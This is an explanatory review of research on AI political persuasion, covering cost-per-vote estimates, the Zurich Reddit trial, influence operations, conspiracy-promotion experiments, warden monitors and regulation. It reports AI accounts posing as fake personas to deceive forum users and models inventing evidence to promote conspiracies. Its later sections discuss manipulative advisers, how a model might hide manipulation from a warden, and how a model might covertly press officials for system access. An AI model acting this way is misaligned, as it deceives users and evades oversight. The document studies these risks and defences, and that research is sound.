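In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points remained. They then tried three ways of attracting people to a chatbot and assumed that each conversation would have the same lasting 5-point effect.

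Their first attempt was an advertisement on Meta, the company that owns Facebook. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including five cents to run the model. If one conversation in 20 wins a vote, each vote costs about $74.

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
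| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, keeping 1% of its effect | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, keeping 14% of its effect | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |

The estimates in the table don't establish whether chatbots or advertisements are cheaper, because the result depends on how much of its experimental effect each is assumed to keep in the real world. Chatbots are cheaper in the first four rows, which give the researchers' estimates. The researchers assumed that a chatbot would keep all of its effect and that an advertisement would keep only 1%, the lowest answer from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they had asked about advertisements. The last row uses the median answer, 14%, and there a chatbot costs seven to ten times as much as advertising. If a chatbot also kept only 14%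 of its effect, each vote it won would cost about $340 to $530.

The models in those experiments were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. A year later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than the advertisements. Doubling a model's persuasiveness halves the cost per vote if the effect lasts as long.

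Better arguments don't get more people to start talking to a chatbot, though. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered a dollar, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes, with the votes equal to 0.04% of the people who saw it. Even that may be too high, because a university ran these advertisements, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations.

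### The Reddit trial

AI can skip recruitment by joining conversations that people have already started. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly did this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Accounts run by AI posted more than 1,700 comments. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the original poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

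In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments usually did. They did not randomly assign posts to AI or human replies, so differences in which posts each answered could explain part of the gap. A delta can also mark a small change of mind, and nobody checked whether it lasted. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so they were far more receptive than people who receive an unexpected text.

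The researchers had not asked anyone's permission. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the trial only when it was over. In some comments the AI claimed to be a victim of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this wasn't binding. When the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The moderators then made the trial public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

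The trial is weak evidence about how much more persuasive AI is than people. It is better evidence that AI accounts can pass as human, because they took part in the forum for about four months without the moderators finding out.

### Known influence operations

Governments and propagandists don't answer to ethics committees, so they could run similar accounts for years. The operations that investigators have caught achieved little. In 2024 OpenAI published its first report on covert campaigns that had used its models, including operations from Russia, China and Iran. It rated five of them, none higher than 2, on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that provoke a government response or violence. Tadepalli notes that many such operations got no replies from other people, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their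 own posts.

*Digital Yard Signs*, a paper from Clemson University, describes another network, in which at least 686 accounts run by AI produced more than 130,000 posts aimed at influencing the 2024 American election. Those figures don't show how many real people read the posts or changed their minds. After the election, PolitiFact concluded that the expected flood of AI misinformation had not materialised, and that the misleading claims that did spread mostly relied on older techniques.

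These cases are a biased sample, since investigators are more likely to catch clumsy operations than skilful ones. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so its reports would not include a government that ran an open model on its own computers. Most of the evidence dates from 2024, when models were less capable than they are now.

### Is AI persuasion missing from the real world?

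Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments, somebody would have seen the results by now. His main example is the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had worked, he expects Republicans would have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that influence operations have attracted no audience, and that he sees many bots on social media but no sign that they persuade anyone.

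His explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants have promised their attention, they read long messages, and they trust the source by default. He also suspects that people who volunteer to have their opinions challenged don't hold them very strongly.

The election result is poor evidence for this argument. Even if AI-generated advertisements failed to persuade voters, conversations might still work. The president's party usually loses ground in the midterms, and without a control group, nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. A voter persuaded by an advertisement in September would already count as a Republican in the October polls, so the advertisements could have worked without causing a polling error.

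A bigger problem is that the effect is probably too small to detect. In the texting example, 340 votes per million people amount to 0.034 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the four-point polling error. The results would look the same whether AI had changed a few thousand votes or none. They are only weak evidence against a swing of several points towards Republicans, because a larger swing in the other direction could have hidden it.

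His point about hidden influence is open to a similar objection. Successful covert accounts would look like ordinary people, and the Reddit trial went unnoticed until the researchers revealed it. A reader's failure to spot persuasive bots is therefore little evidence that there are none, though this doesn't show that many such operations exist.

The eight-week experiment supports his conclusion much better than the election does, because it had a control group. It also helps to separate his explanations, because the researchers drew both groups at random from the same pool of users and the open conversation had a large effect. Weakly held opinions therefore can't explain why the hidden arguments did so little, but scarce and brief exposure can. All the participants had volunteered, however, so the experiment can't show how the millions who ignored the invitation would have responded. Chen,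 Kalla and colleagues found that people from a paid survey site engaged more with their chatbot than people who came through an advertisement.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

No outreach is needed to reach voters who ask a chatbot for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from getting through the first round of the city's mayoral election. She asked the chatbot Claude which candidate to vote for, and it recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. She had already chosen her goal, so this was closer to tactical advice than to persuasion.

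Estimates of how common it is to ask chatbots about politics depend on whether they count people or conversations. In May 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 people how they expected to learn about that year's candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% thought they were likely to use a chatbot, while 68% expected to read news articles and 62% to talk to friends, family or colleagues.

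Elections make up a small share of all chatbot conversations. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%. On the chatbot service that Velez and colleagues built, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. These low figures can be consistent with a much larger share of voters asking chatbots about the election. If someone has 200 conversations with a chatbot during a campaign and asks about the election in one of them, they count as a voter who asked, even though only 0.5% of their conversations concerned the election.

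People who ask a chatbot about politics are paying attention and want an answer, while people who saw the hidden remarks about UBI may not have been. But Velez and colleagues point out that those who ask are probably the most politically engaged, and that such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change. This applies less to primaries and local races, where even an engaged voter may know little about the candidates. Canvassers were also far more effective in a primary than in general elections.

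Chatbots can inform voters. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 to use a chatbot that explained where the parties stood on the issues they cared about. The chatbot had large effects on what they knew. Better information may change how people vote even if no one tried to influence them, so a change in votes after using such a chatbot would not by itself be a sign of manipulation.

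Campaigns are already trying to influence chatbots' answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised candidates to state their positions on specific issues clearly on their websites, because chatbots draw on those pages. Chatbots also frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews. Updating a website costs a campaign much less than texting a million people, and rival campaigns can do the same. But campaigns have no comparable way to counter a bias that a company builds into its chatbot, which would affect every voter who asked.

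## Whether stronger AI could go much further, and what could limit it

Experiments on AI persuasion usually test models that are months old by the time the results come out, so they can't show how persuasive the next models will be, and people have had to rely on argument instead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in an October 2023 post (reproduced by Tadepalli) that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. Three years later, AI models can beat expert debaters in short typed conversations, but they have had little measurable effect on people who did not sign up to be persuaded. Altman set no date or test, so his forecast is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

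### Better than the best human persuaders

*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), an essay published by the research group Forethought, uses "superhuman persuasion" to mean being clearly better than the best human persuaders in several important ways. This does not require hypnosis or arguments that nobody can resist. The essay's examples of the human best are Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics and the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. Such people are uncertain benchmarks, because most famous politicians rose to power once, in one country, which makes it hard to separate their skill from luck and timing.

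Linch rates the persuasive ability of mid-2026 models between that of experts and the best humans in laboratory conversations, but only between that of ordinary people and professionals outside the lab. One reason for the lower rating is that people whose jobs depend on persuasion seem to use AI about as much as other office workers do, while software engineers use it far more. If AI could already do most of a salesperson's work at a professional level, sales teams should have adopted it as eagerly as engineers have.

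Laboratory tests may also underestimate what models can do. In an earlier essay, Linch compares two results for GPT-4o on arguments like those posted on the forum r/changemyview. Paid reviewers for OpenAI ranked its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies. In the Zurich researchers' secret trial, its accounts reached the 98th percentile of the forum's users, but they invented personal histories, which an ordinary experiment would not allow. Dishonesty may not explain the gap, however, because reviewers' ratings and the forum's awards for changing someone's mind measure different things.

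Linch has also become less confident in the order of events that Altman predicted. After new reports that AI is speeding up AI research, Linch thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do that research entirely by itself. If it arrives afterwards, the first models to outdo the best human persuaders may be far more capable in other ways than any that researchers have tested on people.

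### Finding deals instead of playing tricks

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that AI could become superhumanly persuasive without deceiving anyone. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to show them that it is in their interest, which is easiest when it's true. An AI that was very good at finding actions that benefited both itself and the other person could persuade people with honest evidence. Binder calls this a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, because any skill at manipulation would add to it.

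Someone who knows what many people want can arrange trades among them and take a share of the gains, even though any two of them may have little to offer each other. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. Senators got their committee seats largely by seniority, so many sat on committees they did not much want. Johnson treated all 203 seats as tradable and talked senators into exchanges that left them better off, grateful to him and wary of crossing him. He did the same with votes, campaign money and local projects, and became very powerful even though many senators disliked and distrusted him.

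Johnson had only about a hundred colleagues. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs who might trade with each other, and a group of 10,000 contains about 50 million, more than any human could keep track of. An AI might search them all, and each person it helped would have a reason to tell it more. Binder thinks this could be dangerous even if every deal were fair. Anyone who refused a deal would lose all of its benefit but barely reduce the AI's power, so people might all accept their deals and together give the AI more power than any of them wanted it to have.

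The size of this lower bound depends on how many good deals exist. An AI might easily find something that a senator, a supplier or an ambitious employee wants. It has much less to offer a voter for changing their mind about immigration. Johnson also got much of what he wanted by giving seats, votes and money in exchange, which many researchers would count as incentives rather than persuasion. Binder's argument therefore better supports the claim that AI could get many people to act as it wished than the claim that it could change what they believe. His evidence is the career of one senator, and none of the conversation experiments let a model bargain.

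### Relationships and control of information

The experiments also leave out influence through close relationships. *Risks from AI persuasion* finds no clear examples of easy ways to influence people on a large scale, and argues that short contact with a stranger is unlikely to change anyone's important decisions. But it also argues that friends and partners probably influence people much more, and that the main limit on such influence is how much personal time a persuader can give. A chatbot can give that time to millions of people at once, so it could have a large effect with only ordinary skill at persuasion. Eight weeks of regular use did not make a chatbot's hidden remarks about basic income very persuasive, but the participants used it for everyday tasks, not as a friend.

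A persuader can also gain by controlling what evidence people see. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much a persuader can gain this way when all the evidence is genuine and the listener reasons perfectly. In their example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run but has to report the result. An investigation that always distinguished the guilty from the innocent would lead to 30 convictions for every 100 defendants.

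The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the people it implicates are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions, even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. Sixty is the maximum, because if the investigation implicated any more innocent people, fewer than half of those implicated would be guilty and the judge would stop convicting.

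An AI system that decided what to look up for someone would be in a similar position to the prosecutor, because it could choose sources that would probably favour one side and still report them accurately. The prosecutor's advantage disappears if the defence can order a perfect investigation of its own, because the judge then convicts only the 30 who are guilty. Choosing sources in this way therefore works best on people who get most of their information from one system.

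### Persuading one official

Influencing a population is a different task from influencing one important person. A campaign can win a close election by changing one vote in a hundred, but someone who needs a particular official to approve a payment or give access to a computer system either succeeds or fails. Average effects across thousands of volunteers are a poor guide to the odds of persuading that official, because officials have advisers to consult, rules to follow and jobs to lose.

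A persuader has better odds if it can approach many officials. Suppose any one of 30 officials could grant an AI's request, and each has an independent 5% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The AI would probably succeed, even though few people would call a 5% success rate per official superhuman.

However, failed attempts can expose the plan. Suppose the AI approaches the officials one at a time, each official who refuses has a 10% chance of reporting it, and the first report stops the plan. Each approach then has a 5% chance of success and a 9.5% chance of exposure, and the overall chance of success falls from 79% to about 34%. An organisation can therefore protect itself by making these approaches easy to report, even if it can't make its staff harder to persuade.

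### Bigger models and single messages

The best evidence against rapid growth in persuasiveness comes from short written messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans. Participants in the AI group each read one message of about 150 to 250 words on one of ten policies. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points.

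The researchers measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns during training. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points to persuasiveness, so going from 30 billion parameters to 300 billion helped no more than going from 1 billion to 10 billion, although it takes far more computing power. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers.

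The argument for a ceiling depends on why the larger models did better, because a logarithmic curve alone would keep rising, though slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues scored messages on features such as length, emotional language and readability. The only feature that reliably predicted persuasiveness was whether the message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once the researchers adjusted for it, model size no longer made a significant difference. The best models already had perfect scores on this feature, so they could not improve further in this way. The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for a single message, but thought it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

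Later results for conversations only partly support this forecast. Larger models were again only slightly more persuasive, but according to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, different training methods raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Someone who looked only at model size in 2024 would have missed most of the ways AI became more persuasive.

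The scale also leaves room for much larger effects. If people start at 50 on average, a perfect persuader would move them by 50 points, about three times the roughly 16 points estimated for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

### Attention and rival persuaders

A model can't persuade people who ignore it, however good its arguments are. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. The eight-week trial and the low reply rates to campaign texts support his view. Tadepalli makes much the same argument but explicitly excludes AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Such a system would already have people's attention, as would a popular chatbot or companion.

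*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that AI might need only a slight advantage over humans, but it also gives an evolutionary reason why AI may have less room to overtake people at persuasion than at mathematics. People who could persuade others probably had more children, so the human mind may already be close to its best at persuasion. This argument applies better to charm and reading faces than to recalling 30 relevant facts in a few seconds, an ability that was under little evolutionary pressure. AI's lead over expert debaters seems to have come mostly from its speed and the length of its replies.

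Other AI systems could also cancel part of a persuader's effect, as the misleading petition about climate science cancelled the effect of an accurate chart. Binder expects competition to make AIs offer people better deals and keep less for themselves. He suggests that people might have a "guardian-angel AI" to judge those offers and negotiate on their behalf. But he warns that competition may not last, because a slightly better AI could use the money and influence from its deals to get further ahead.

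AI can already be more persuasive than skilled humans in typed conversations, and developers can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. But researchers have not shown that AI can out-persuade skilled humans in long relationships, in negotiations or with officials, and they have not tested most of these cases. The lack of evidence is not reassuring in itself, but it means that estimates of how far stronger AI could go are still mostly guesses.

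### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Developers can limit how a model uses its persuasive skill. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that argued for or against it, and rated it again. The researchers checked the theories and found that 91% were false.

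| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading these theories as at debunking them, except when it had to be accurate. The experiments had no control group, but in similar experiments people who chatted about something else hardly changed their ratings. Debunking produced very large changes more often. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far. But people rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking with it.

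The standard safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference. A simple instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced the rise in belief by more than 60% without significantly weakening the debunking. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Those conversations explain a little under half of the instruction's effect on the rise in belief. The rest came from conversations in which the model did promote the theory but had less convincing material.

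Belief still rose. A model can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context or putting suggestive facts side by side. Among the conversations promoting the belief, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised it by 5.1 points with the accuracy instruction and 11.5 points without it. Checking a model's claims one by one would miss some of the manipulation.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, shows that a developer can build in much stronger resistance. The researchers allowed all four models to invent evidence. Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 promoted it in only 21%. It usually argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. That resistance protects people only from propagandists who use GPT-5.2.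 The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards, and propagandists could do the same with a model they run themselves.

### Undoing the damage

After the promoting conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the promoting conversation. This suggests that an AI's lie is not hard to correct if someone who knows exactly what the AI claimed does so immediately. Outside an experiment, a person may never learn that a chatbot has misled them, and there may be no record of the conversation that anyone else can check.

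People were also more careful about what they said in public than about what they believed. In the last experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would probably post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised that share by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking bots might therefore have the advantage on a platform where they competed with bots promoting conspiracy theories. But nobody posted anything, and people may be less careful when they post for real.

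### A second model that watches the first

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to Binder's guardian angel. The "warden" is a second AI model that reads a user's conversation with the first as it happens and can privately warn the user of manipulation. It can't block the first model or change its replies. 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which business strategy to present, which fund to invest in, and how much access to give a program helping to build a website. In two of the four, the adviser secretly tried to steer them to a bad choice, such as giving the program access to all their personal files.

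People made the choice that the manipulative adviser wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some people would have chosen badly without any manipulation, so the 65.4% doesn't show how much the adviser changed their choices. But people were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the 35-point difference is a fair measure of the warden's effect. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser. In simulations where an AI model took the place of the user, a warden no more capable than that simulated user reduced the adviser's success from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as capable as the adviser reduced it to 10.8%.

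The warden's main drawback is false alarms. When the adviser was honest, people made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often if they had a warden. This matters a great deal if most advisers are honest. If 1% were manipulative, then in 10,000 conversations the warden would prevent 35 bad choices and cause about 850 people to turn down good advice. It would prevent more mistakes than it caused only if at least one adviser in five were manipulative. This counts every mistake equally, and some of the false alarms did little harm, because people often found a safer way to share the files that the program needed. A warden still makes most sense when a bad choice would do serious harm, such as giving away access to a computer system.

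The advisers in this study were also not told that a warden was watching. A model that expected one might hide its manipulation better, or tell the user in advance to ignore the warden's warnings.

### Labels and warnings

Labelling a message as AI-generated is much easier than running a second model, but it doesn't seem to make the message less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no effect from labelling a chatbot, perhaps because nearly everyone already knew what it was. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a written argument for a policy and told some of them that an AI model had produced it. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written it, compared with about 95% of those who saw one, so the label told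 most of them something new. The message was just as persuasive either way.

People resist more when they learn that an AI may be trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some participants before a political conversation that AI models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%. Telling people which side the model would take did not add a significant benefit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had found that showing people the chatbot's actual instructions reduced the change by about half, so a general warning may work nearly as well.

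The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall. But participants saw them just before the conversation, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. A warning may also weaken honest persuasion, since it doesn't help people tell misleading arguments from sound ones. *Just the Facts* found no clear reduction in persuasion when people who believed a conspiracy theory knew that the AI would try to change their minds. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes.

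### Laws and company rules

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation and imposes a duty to disclose. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

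A chatbot that argues openly with accurate facts would probably fall outside this ban. Even when a system deceives people, it may be hard to prove that it changed a particular person's decision. An experiment can show that 5% more people in one group made a harmful choice, but it usually can't identify which of them would have chosen differently without the system.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. This kind of disclosure made no difference in the experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose also disclosing the purpose of the conversation and the instructions given to the AI, much as EU rules on political advertising require advertisers to name their sponsors. They note that such a disclosure is only as reliable as the organisation that writes it, so regulators would need to be able to check it.

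OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy for handling severe risks from its models, included persuasion among its main risk categories. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Some critics objected. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

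OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", as well as for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models names the same four risks. Harmful manipulation is a narrower category than persuasion, so a model could become much better at honest argument without reaching a higher tier.

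Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Deciding whether a model has reached that threshold will require more than one kind of test. In the company's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal was far more persuasive than written cards when the topic was investments, but not when it was health supplements.
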